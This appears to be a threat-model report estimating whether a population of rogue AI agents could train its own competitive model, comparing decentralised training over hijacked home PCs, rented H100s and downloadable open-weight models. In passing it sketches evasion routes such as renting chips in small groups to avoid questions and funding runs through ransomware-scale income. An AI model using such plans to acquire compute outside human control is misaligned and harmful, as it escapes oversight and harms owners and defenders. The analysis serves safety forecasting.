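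That extrapolates far from a measurement made with eight workers, and there are reasons to think the result could be too high or too low.

The penalty seems to shrink as models grow. The 1.5 comes from experiments by Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. With eight workers, DiLoCo's loss, a measure of prediction error, was 3.9% higher than that of ordinary training for a model with 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% higher for one with 2.4 billion. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that a newer version with eight workers matched ordinary training on benchmarks for models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. So the penalty at eight workers may be close to zero for models large enough to interest a rogue population.

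With many more workers, the result depends heavily on the method. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, trained a 178-million-parameter model with up to 128 workers. The loss was 16.5% higher with standard DiLoCo than with ordinary training, and a better way of combining the updates cut this to 9.7%. Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, changed the optimiser, the rule each worker uses to turn its calculations into changes to the weights. With 96 workers and a 512-million-parameter model, the loss rose by 12% with AdamW, the standard optimiser, but by only 2.1% with SPlus.

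The 2.1% figure slightly understates the disadvantage against a datacentre, because it compares SPlus with itself. When all the machines are in one place, SPlus does slightly worse than the best optimiser, which is what a datacentre would use. With 96 workers, SPlus's loss was 3.9% higher than the best centralised result.

Charles and colleagues' results give a rough way to convert the 3.9% gap in loss into compute. Their model with 550 million parameters took about 2.7 times as much compute as the one with 335 million, and its loss was just under 5% lower. At that rate, closing a 3.9% gap takes about 2.2 times as much compute, which is close to the factor of 2.4 that Epoch AI's rule predicts. With AdamW the factor would be around ten. These conversions are crude, since the two groups trained on different text. Still, they suggest that Epoch AI's rule is reasonable for a population that uses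 the best published methods, and much too optimistic for one that doesn't. It is unclear whether the rule still holds at ten thousand workers.

### The largest runs so far

The table compares three models trained over the internet with Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a datacentre and released in 2023. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) measured each model's score on MMLU, a test of multiple-choice questions in dozens of academic subjects. Training compute is calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens.

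| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.75 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 70B (datacentre) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

Consilience 40B, from the company Nous Research, shows why these runs shouldn't be judged by their size. It took almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but scored no better on MMLU than the 25% expected from guessing among four possible answers.

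Covenant-72B did much better. It beat Llama 2 70B on MMLU with a little over half the compute, though it was slightly behind on some other tests. Decentralised training may still have a penalty, because Covenant's developers could draw on almost three more years of work on training data and methods. They think data and training recipes explain most of the differences between the models. The chat version was weaker in places, scoring 63.9% on a set of school maths problems, against 79.0% for K2-Chat, a datacentre-trained model of similar size. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have enjoyed using in 2023 or 2024.

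The run was open to anyone, and participants earned cryptocurrency for useful work. An automated system tested their updates and selected up to 20 to include in each round. At least 70 participants contributed at some point, and about 17 contributed in an average round. They trained for 20 minutes at a time, compressed their updates by a factor of more than 146, and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging them. The machines therefore spent about 94% of their time training, compared with 82% for INTELLECT-1. Lidin and colleagues assumed an upload speed of 110 megabits per second, less than twice Epoch AI's figure for a typical home.

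Participants used datacentre hardware, not home computers. Each needed at least eight B200s, which are among Nvidia's most powerful datacentre chips, so an average round used at least 135 B200s. INTELLECT-1 also ran on datacentre hardware, with up to 112 H100 chips in 14 groups of eight.

Memory is one reason for the requirement. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the machine has to store the gradients and the optimiser's records as well as the weights. A model with 72 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.2 terabytes. Eight B200s have enough, but holding one copy on gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each would take 48 of them, and they would have to pass intermediate results to each other over home connections at every step. Covenant-72B shows that a couple of dozen powerful servers in different places can train a decent model, but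 it is very weak evidence about what hijacked home computers could do.

Sharing updates would also get harder with more participants. Each Covenant participant downloaded everyone else's updates directly, which works with 20 participants. Ten thousand participants would have to combine updates in stages, and each stage would add delay and could fail.

### A contest instead of a shared run

Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* came from participants competing to improve a model instead of training it together. Anyone could take the current best version, train it further however they liked, and submit the result. A submission that predicted text better by a clear enough margin became the new version to beat. The contest ran from June 2 to August 10, 2026.

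The winner has 8.6 billion parameters and scored 75.3% on MMLU, well above Covenant-72B, which has about eight times as many parameters. Dendrite Holdings doesn't say whether it checked the training data for test questions, so some of that score might come from memorised answers. It also doesn't give the total compute the contestants used.

A contest like this might suit scattered rogue agents, because they would hardly need to communicate and a group that lost its machines wouldn't hold up the others. But the contestants don't pool their compute. Only 203 of the 2,163 challenges succeeded, so more than nine in ten submissions added nothing to the final model. Every contestant also has to be able to train the whole model alone, so a thousand small groups of agents could make more attempts than one group, but they couldn't train a larger model.

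People in this field have announced bigger runs more often than they have finished them. In *Teutonic is live*, TAO Daily, a site that promotes the cryptocurrency network behind both Covenant-72B and Teutonic-I, quotes the contest's founder promising to train a trillion-parameter model. The model released in August had less than a hundredth as many parameters. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports a demonstration of training a 176-billion-parameter model across four internet-connected nodes. This suggests that very large models can be split this way, but it falls far short of a completed run, and Victor gives no test scores or number of training tokens.

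Academic and nonprofit groups can get more compute by applying for grants, which a rogue population can't do. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the foundation of Lori Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, donated the computing for a model that uses 23 billion parameters at a time and trains on 18 trillion tokens. Training it takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B.

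### Is decentralised training catching up?

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised training runs had grown 600,000-fold in compute since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs were growing about 5-fold a year. The decentralised runs were still about a thousand times smaller, but if both trends continued, they would catch up around the middle of 2031.

Recent growth looks slower than 20 times a year. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and came out about 16 months later, which is growth of a little under 5 times a year. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, and a single large project could change the estimate. But growing 20 times a year is much easier when the runs are tiny, and on this comparison the compute used in decentralised training has grown only about as fast as compute at the frontier.

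Epoch AI doubts that decentralised developers will reach the frontier this decade, mainly because they would struggle to gather enough machines. It uses two earlier projects to estimate how many they might get.

Folding@home is a volunteer project in which people lend their computers to simulate how proteins move. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. A hundred days at that rate would come to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to what developers used for GPT-4. A sixfold efficiency penalty for decentralised training would reduce that to the equivalent of 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Both figures assume that the network stays at its peak for the whole hundred days. Training is also harder to distribute than Folding@home's work, because the volunteers' computers can run separate simulations without waiting for each other.

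Bitcoin miners own about $30 billion of equipment and buildings. The same money would pay for an AI datacentre able to do a training run of around 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, although mining chips themselves can't train AI models. Miners built up that much hardware because Bitcoin paid them well for years. A rogue population could also try paying people to supply hardware, but it would need a comparable source of income.

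From these two cases, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger. In both cases, owners chose to leave their machines running for their own reasons, so the cases probably overstate how much compute rogue AIs could gather from people who would disconnect the AIs if they noticed them.

### Example 1: 100,000 home computers

Suppose a rogue population controls 100,000 home computers with good gaming cards, each with a peak speed of 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Assume that it gets 10% of that speed on average, because owners switch their machines off or use them for other things, and because slow connections leave the cards waiting. Assume also that it can keep this up for 60 days, which is about 5.2 million seconds, without anyone stopping the run. The total is

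100,000 × 1.6 × 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 5.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

With a sixfold penalty, that is equivalent to about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of ordinary training, about three times the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

The size of the penalty depends on how the population organises the machines. If every card were a separate worker, Epoch AI's rule would give a factor of about 9 and an effective total below 10²⁴. This setup probably wouldn't work, because a card with 24 gigabytes of memory can only train a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, and each worker would get too little text per step. Epoch AI's calculation for DeepSeek V3 uses batches of 63 million tokens, which would leave each of 100,000 workers with 630 tokens per step, about a page of writing. If the population instead used 48 cards to hold each copy of a 72-billion-parameter model, it would have about 2,000 workers and a factor of about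 4.4, but the cards in each group would lose time passing data between homes. A factor of six is a reasonable middle estimate.

The other assumptions are probably too generous. The network in this example performs 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, about two-thirds of what Folding@home reached at its peak with volunteers' machines. If hijacked machines lasted ten days instead of 60, or ran at 2% instead of 10%, the answer would fall in proportion.

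### Example 2: rented chips

Now suppose that the population rents Nvidia H100s and wants to do a run of 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 12 times as much as Covenant-72B. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. The run would take

5.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.45 × 10¹⁰ seconds

of work on one chip, or about 4 million hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, it would cost about $8 million. The cost moves in step with the price, so it would be $6 million at $1.50 an hour and $12 million at $3.

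The population would need about 2,800 chips to finish the run in 60 days. That is about 0.02% of the world's AI computing power, which Epoch AI put at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Keeping rogue agents away from most of the world's chips wouldn't be enough to prevent a run of this size.

At the same price, renting enough H100s to match the home computers' 1.4 × 10²⁴ effective FLOP would take just under a million H100-hours and cost about $2 million. A population that got the home computers for nothing would save that money, but it would have to take over and keep control of 100,000 of them. Agents that can earn money would probably do better to spend it on rented chips. If they did control that many home computers, they could use them for work that doesn't need fast connections, such as generating practice attempts for reinforcement learning, which matters more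 for adapting a downloaded model than for training one from scratch.

The $8 million figure is for chips that are all in one place, with fast connections between them. A population might have trouble renting 2,800 chips together without attracting questions. If it rented them in groups of eight from many different providers, it would have about 350 workers. Epoch AI's rule then gives a penalty of about 3, so the run would cost around $25 million and take six months instead of two. Adding more groups to finish sooner would raise the penalty further. The best of the newer optimisers might lower it.

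The figure also covers only the final training run, and a developer has a lot of other things to pay for:

- Experiments come first, and agents hoping to beat open developers through better methods would need a great many of them.
- Some runs fail. Consilience 40B shows that a developer can spend a large amount of compute and get a model that does no better than chance on a standard test.
- Public collections of web text are free, and Covenant-72B used one for nearly all its training. Good examples of programming and agents' work are harder to come by, and generating them takes compute.
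- Post-training is extra too.

The whole project might therefore cost several times as much as the final run. Even so, $25 million is five ransomware payments of the average size Rohlf gives for 2024. A population that could earn that much, and find someone willing to rent it the chips, could afford more training compute than any decentralised project in the table has used.

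## How good the downloadable models are

The $8 million run on rented H100s would take about as much compute as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, which had the highest ECI score of any open-weight model when it came out in January 2026. By November anyone could download a much better model, so a population that had spent the year matching K2.5 would have had no reason to use its own model.

### The best open models in December 2026

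The best downloadable model is now Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on November 4. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale. K3.1 Pro scores 337, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, came out on December 1 and scores 323.

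Z.ai's GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, was the best open model at cyber tasks in October. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in a controlled test the model built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. DeepSeek V4 Pro, also Chinese, is a little over half the size of Kimi K3 and costs far less to run.

K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, which came out in July. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) used early benchmark results to calculate an ECI score of 155.5 for K3 (90% confidence interval 153.9 to 158.2). K3.1 Pro should score higher. It matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index, and *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives Fable 5.1 an ECI score of 166. But K3 scored a few points lower on the ECI than its result on Artificial Analysis's main index had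 suggested, so K3.1 Pro's ECI score could be anywhere from about 156 to 166.

Moonshot hasn't disclosed how many tokens it trained K3 on, so the compute is a guess. According to 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article from a Chinese financial news site, K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.78 trillion parameters for each token. K2.5 uses 32 billion, and Epoch AI's compute estimate for that model implies about 30 trillion training tokens. If Moonshot used 30 trillion for K3 too, the total was

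6 × 104 × 10⁹ × 30 × 10¹² ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The other compute figures below are Epoch AI's.

| Model | Weights released | Total parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | about 120 billion | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 671 billion | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 1 trillion | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |
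| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | about 1.9 × 10²⁵ (assumes 30 trillion tokens) | about 155.5 (preliminary) |

At $2 per H100-hour, a run the size of K3's would cost about $26 million in one datacentre. If the population rented 2,800 chips in groups of eight from many providers, the threefold penalty for scattering them would raise the cost to nearly $80 million, and the run would take about 19 months. That is more than twice as long as the longest run Epoch AI thinks worthwhile. Using more chips would shorten the run but increase the penalty. The run would also only match K3's compute, without the extra post-training that went into K3.1 Pro.

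### Why Kimi K2.5 is so far ahead of Covenant-72B

Kimi K2.5 took about 12 times as much compute to train as Covenant-72B, which performed roughly as well as Llama 2 70B, released in July 2023. K2.5 scored slightly above OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. On that rough comparison, K2.5 is at least 21 months ahead of Covenant-72B, even though it came out about two months earlier.

Twelve times the compute seems to explain only part of that gap. Compute for frontier runs grows about fivefold a year and training methods become about three times as efficient, so effective compute at the frontier grows about 15-fold a year, or about 110-fold over 21 months. K2.5's extra compute accounts for a factor of 12. By Epoch AI's rule, training Covenant-72B across roughly 17 scattered participants would account for another factor of 1.7. That leaves a factor of about five unexplained. This estimate is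 crude, and the real figure is probably larger because Llama 2 was already behind the best closed models when it came out.

Other models also show that more training compute doesn't guarantee a higher score on the ECI. GPT-4 took 3.6 times as much compute as K2.5 and scored 22 points lower. xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, scored about a point lower than K2.5, though Epoch AI speculatively estimates that it took 86 times as much compute.

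Post-training is the best-supported explanation, because developers sometimes change it without changing the pretrained base. DeepSeek gained seven ECI points that way when it turned V3 into R1. More recently, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with substantially more post-training compute, which went into reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of work. The score on Moonshot's own test of long coding jobs rose from 56% to 61%. Raschka's figures, which don't rely on the developer, also show an improvement. K3 was 95 days behind the closed models at release, while K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, even though the closed models had improved in the meantime.

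The earlier Kimi models are less clear evidence. Epoch AI's *Kimi K2* page gives the original K2 a score of 141, and K2.6 reached 151.6 within about nine months. But K2.5 took more compute than the version before it, and some of the extra compute may have gone to further pretraining.

The design of the model also matters. Covenant-72B uses all its parameters for every token, whereas K2.5 uses only 32 billion of its trillion, so K2.5 can hold much more knowledge for the same training compute. According to 华尔街见闻, changes to K3's design, together with better engineering, made training nearly 2.5 times as efficient. That figure doesn't separate the gains from design from the gains from engineering.

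A scattered population would have trouble copying this design, because the feature that saves compute also makes the model harder to train on small groups of machines. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a trillion-parameter model takes about 16 terabytes of memory for each copy, 14 times as much as Covenant-72B needed. A single worker would need about a dozen servers, each with eight B200 chips, linked by fast connections.

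Data probably explains a good deal as well, but the evidence is thinner. K2.5 was trained on about 27 times as many tokens as Covenant-72B, but that difference is already counted in the compute. Better data could make a difference at equal compute, but developers say little about theirs. None of the sixteen notable open releases listed in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A population could copy a published design in an afternoon, but it would have to work out the data for itself.

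Distillation's contribution is the hardest to quantify, and nobody outside the companies knows how much it helped K2.5. Anthropic has repeatedly traced attempts to distil its models back to Chinese labs, and scaling01 thinks distillation accounts for at least some of those labs' progress. Their scores on Artificial Analysis's main index have risen faster than American labs' scores since about autumn 2025, even though they have less compute. But scaling01 lists other possible reasons: following a leader is easier than leading, the index tests skills that developers can readily train for, and the comparison uses the two fastest-improving Chinese labs.

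So a population with K2.5's compute and Covenant-72B's methods wouldn't get K2.5. It would get a better Covenant-72B.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models shows how soon a population of rogue AIs could expect to get today's closed capabilities for free, though it isn't part of the break-even condition. Most estimates of the gap measure how long ago the best closed models were as capable as the best open model is now.

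Several estimates use broad collections of benchmarks. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open models trailed by an average of eight ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An analysis from spring 2026 set thresholds on 17 benchmarks, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. It separated public benchmarks from private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Mozilla instead used METR's data on how long a task models can complete.

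Others have measured cyber ability separately. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* uses a version of the ECI that includes only cyber tests. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests on short hacking tasks and longer attacks against simulated networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives its July estimate and some newer results.

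| What the estimate covers | Source | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's main index, Kimi K3 | scaling01 | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | December 2026 | 3 months |
| ECI, average since January | Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of tasks | Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| ECI, Kimi K3 | scaling01 | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
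| Nine public benchmarks | The 17-benchmark analysis | Spring 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Cyber tasks and simulated networks | AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| ECI for cyber tests | Barry | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | The 17-benchmark analysis | Spring 2026 | 8 to 10 months |

Some of the spread comes from the choice of tests. Agent work and short coding problems make up 58% of Artificial Analysis's main index, and K3 is very good at those. The ECI covers a wider range of tasks and accounts for each benchmark's difficulty. K3 did badly on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, scoring below a closed model seven months older. A rogue population would presumably care more about agent work than mathematics, so the shorter lag might be more relevant.

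But developers also know which skills the popular tests reward. The gap on private benchmarks was nearly twice the gap on public ones, which suggests that developers of open models either let test questions into their training data or train heavily for that sort of question. The gap on real work could then be even longer.

The eight-to-ten-month figure may overstate the gap, though. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should. The method also measures how long open models took to cross a threshold after the frontier did, which can be longer than the lag of the model that crosses it. Kimi K2.5 was less than ten months behind the frontier, but it contributed a ten-month gap on one benchmark because no earlier open model had crossed that threshold.

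Closed models don't always lead by much on private tests. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 came second to Claude Fable 5 on a fully private test of office work. K3 took nearly an hour per task.

How K3.1 Pro compares with closed models at coding depends on the test. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets coding agents realistic tasks, Moonshot AI reports a score of 65.7%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. The data company Surge AI has a test of 60 tasks in which agents must find their way around unfamiliar systems and notice hidden risks. K3.1 Pro scored 16.7% on that test, behind GPT-6 Astra at 31.1% and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which led with 50.6%. Not every closed model beat K3.1 Pro, since Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 16.1%. But agents that have to survive without human help would need the kind of judgement this test measures, and K3.1 Pro seems to have much less of it than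 the best closed models.

The gap also depends on when it is measured. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later, because no better open model had appeared. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) points out that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so it is a mistake to compare models over several years using one fixed set of benchmarks.

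The gap in cyber ability between downloadable and closed models seems fairly stable. AISI measured it at six to ten months through most of 2025, before the July estimate of four to seven. In December it found that K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks, and concluded that the gap had broadly held. The models a population can download have therefore been improving at cyber work about as fast as the closed frontier, at least since the summer.

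All these figures leave out closed models that companies haven't released. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Measured from that date, any lag behind Mythos Preview would be six weeks longer. Raschka notes that companies may have reached a given score earlier with private models. Open developers also hold models back while they test them, which makes the true gap larger because a population of rogue agents can't download those models yet. The gap would matter most in a conflict, because a company defending itself against rogue agents could use its unreleased models.

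For a population deciding whether to train, the time open models will take to reach today's closed frontier matters more than the backward-looking figures. It is usually longer than those figures suggest, because closed models sometimes improve in large jumps. In July scaling01 estimated that Moonshot would need about 8.6 months from the announcement of Mythos Preview to match it, which happens to be Epoch AI's central estimate for the longest worthwhile training run. If the same delay applies now, a population that started such a run in December 2026 would finish just as an open model about as good as Claude Fable 5.2 became available.

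### What a population can run

Downloading K3.1 Pro is free, but running it takes a lot of hardware. K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters, which take up 5.56 terabytes at two bytes each and would fill 70 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory. Storing the parameters less precisely saves space but lowers quality somewhat. At one byte each they fit on 35 chips, and at half a byte on 18. The agents need more memory for the text they are working on.

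Renting 35 H100s at $2 an hour each would cost about $50,000 a month. Many agents can share one copy of the model, so a large population could split that cost, but a small group would struggle to pay it. The chips also need fast connections to each other, so the agents couldn't use a collection of home computers instead.

At commercial prices, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the average cost of a task in its tests at $0.94 for K3, $0.32 for GLM-5.2 and $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A population might well use a cheaper model for most of its work and keep K3.1 Pro for difficult jobs. It would compete for chips with legitimate companies that can run the same models at larger scale, so it would need to earn more from each task than they do or pay less for its hardware.

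A population that can afford an $8 million training run could instead run a copy of K3.1 Pro on 35 rented chips for about 13 years. The best model such a population can run is therefore the best open-weight model. This isn't true of a population that depends on home computers.

### The best model for one gaming card

The best model that fits on a 24-gigabyte gaming card is probably Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. Its 27 billion parameters take up about 13.5 gigabytes at half a byte each, which leaves room for the agent's text. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* news page, the model got more than 13,000 likes on Hugging Face in its first month, though that measures popularity more than quality.

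The evidence is better for an earlier model of similar size. The smaller Qwen 3.5 model from February 2026, which has 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time, scored 144.9 in Epoch AI's May data. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 ten months earlier. The difference is within the margin of error, so a model that fits on a gaming card was roughly ten months to a year behind the closed frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarises a consistent finding from August 2025, that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. However, the 144.9 came from Alibaba's hosted version, and a copy compressed to fit on a gaming card might do slightly worse.

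It is less certain whether small models have kept up since then. If they were still a year behind in December 2026, the best of them would be about as good as GPT-5.2, which scored 153.7. That estimate may be too high, because the next model in Alibaba's hosted Flash line, two months later, scored only 0.3 points higher than the one before.

Even so, the best open-weight model that rogue AIs could run is not far behind the best open-weight model overall. In February 2026 the small Qwen was only about three points behind Kimi K2.5, which has nearly 30 times as many parameters.

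### Could a small self-trained model beat it?

Small models take much less compute to train, so a rogue population would come closest to breaking even on them. Suppose Alibaba trained the small Qwen 3.5 model on 30 trillion tokens. With 3 billion parameters in use at a time, that would take 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than Covenant-72B took. It would cost about $750,000 on rented H100s.

The 100,000 hijacked gaming PCs in the earlier example would provide the equivalent of 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP after the penalty for decentralised training, over two and a half times as much. According to the break-even formula, the rogue AIs could train a better model than Alibaba's with methods only 40% as efficient. If the PCs delivered half the assumed compute, the methods would need to be about 80% as efficient.

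Covenant-72B is a reason to doubt this, because it used nearly as much compute and only roughly matched a 2023 model. The calculation also leaves out any contribution from the developer's larger models, which can write training examples for a small model or judge its answers. Those larger models cost far more than $750,000.

Open developers have also been training small models on more data than was once thought sensible. Epoch AI found that the amount of training data per active parameter in open models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models used about 20 times as much as is optimal under the Chinchilla scaling laws, a 2022 rule for dividing compute between model size and data. The extra training makes a model better without increasing the compute needed to run it, which would suit a population of rogue AIs on home computers. But the free models already have that advantage, and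 the population would need tens of trillions of good tokens to match them.

A population could try to close the gap by renting enough chips to run K3.1 Pro for a while, then training a small model on its outputs for use on home computers. This is a sensible plan, but it would work better if the small model started from Qwen3.8-27B rather than from random weights.

Pretraining a small model might still be worthwhile if the population needed a size or design that nobody publishes, for example because its machines had unusual amounts of memory. But Alibaba and others release models in so many sizes that the need would have to be quite specific, and someone might soon release a model that met it.

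## Who gains from more efficient training methods

Researchers keep finding better ways to train models, so the compute needed for a model of any given quality falls every year. This could help a rogue population that is short of chips, but the developers who publish open models use most of the same methods, and the population has to beat the next model they release.

### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

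Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability training methods yield per unit of compute, and there are two main ways to estimate how fast it has grown.

One way to measure progress in training methods is to take a record of past models, estimate how much of their improvement came from extra compute, and attribute the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity growth, which is the growth in output that extra inputs can't explain.

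Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this approach to more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), an efficiency gain of about 2.8-fold each year. However, growth in compute improved the models more than better methods did.

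Their data ends before the first reasoning models, so the estimate describes only earlier progress. Epoch AI's later estimate of about threefold a year is similar, but nobody knows the current rate precisely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that such estimates rest on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of these assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

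It also suggests that most of the progress might come from better data rather than better algorithms. That would put a rogue population at a disadvantage, because it can copy published algorithms but not private datasets. The population's algorithmic efficiency relative to open developers, a in the break-even condition, could easily start below 1.

### Gains that depend on scale

The other way to measure progress is to rebuild old methods and test them against new ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without certain improvements. Most improvements made training less than twice as efficient, and all of them together made it 7.9 times as efficient. Adding other papers' estimates for improvements that Gundlach's team hadn't tested still gave a total gain of less than 100 times, while Ho and colleagues'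 rate implies a gain of about 22,000 times over the same period.

Gundlach and colleagues think the main reason for the difference is that some methods help more as models get larger. They compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target for predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

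They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable training run in 2023. At that scale, they estimated that switching to transformers made training 352 times as efficient, and that adopting the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data improved efficiency a further 3.7-fold. The total gain from all changes was about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. For a run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might have been as low as 20-fold. The estimates for the 2023-scale run rely on a long extrapolation, because their largest model had only 29 million parameters.

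They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than those with little. A rogue population wouldn't necessarily have little compute, though. The $8 million run on rented chips would use over 400 times as much as their 2023 example, so it would get the full benefit of transformers and the Chinchilla rule, both of which are public.

Scale could be more of a problem when agents try to invent something new. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method which works very well in large runs may look unimpressive in small ones, or even make a small model worse. A population that could run only small experiments might therefore test an excellent method and reject it.

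### The access and performance effects

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes what happens when training gets cheaper for everyone. It treats better algorithms and cheaper hardware together, since both lower the cost of reaching a given level of performance. For example, the cost of training an image classifier to a certain accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021.

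When training gets cheaper, more people can afford to train a model of a given quality (the access effect), and anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues imagine a large company, a medium-sized one and a hobbyist, each with a fixed budget. The large company is the first to train a model with some new ability. The medium-sized company can afford one later, and eventually so can the hobbyist, but by then the large company has a better model.

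More efficient training would let a rogue population train the same model for less money, or a better model for the same money. At Epoch AI's rates of progress, the cost of training a given model falls to about a quarter each year, so a model that costs $8 million to train now would cost about $2 million in a year. If the population still spent $8 million then, it could train a model that would cost about $32 million now. But Moonshot's training costs would fall at the same rate, and it has more money to spend.

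Pilz and colleagues assume that each of their three developers has only the models it trains itself. They acknowledge that this stops being true once someone publishes a model's weights, because publication spreads the model's abilities completely and irreversibly. Open releases therefore give a rogue population the benefit of the access effect early and at no cost. Cheaper training would matter much more to that population if developers stopped releasing better open models.

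The gap between large and small developers can shrink if extra performance stops being useful. Computers have been able to identify handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model would add little. If some of a rogue population's work had a similar ceiling, the population might eventually be able to train a model that was good enough for it. But it could also download one, so its own model would at best do the work equally well.

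Pilz and colleagues also discuss contests in which a slight advantage over an opponent matters a lot, such as financial trading. Hacking may be another. If so, a population of rogue AIs could gain a lot from a model only slightly better than the defenders' models, but beating the best open model wouldn't be enough if the defenders were using closed ones.

### Shared methods and private ones

Whether a better method helps the population break even (C × a ÷ p > B) depends on who else knows it. If someone publishes a method that doubles training efficiency, the population's compute goes twice as far, but so does that of whoever trains the next open model. Since a compares the two, it stays the same, and the population is no closer to breaking even. If only the population knew the method, a would double.

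A newly published method can help a rogue AI population for a while, because existing open models were trained without it. But by the time the population finishes its own training run, other developers will probably have used the method too.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* similarly argues that companies with little compute have a chance of overtaking the leaders only if they improve algorithms and data faster than the leaders do, rather than copying the leaders' methods or training on their models' outputs. Even then, the improvements matter only if they help these companies much more than they help companies with more compute.

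Published methods that make decentralised training more efficient do favour a rogue population, because they lower the penalty, p, and a developer with all its chips in one building gains nothing from them. SPlus, the optimiser that works unusually well with many workers, is an example. But these gains are limited, because p can't usefully fall much below 1. If p is 6, eliminating the penalty would multiply the population's effective compute by 6, and after that the population would be in the same position as any other developer with the same compute.

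### Closing a twelvefold gap

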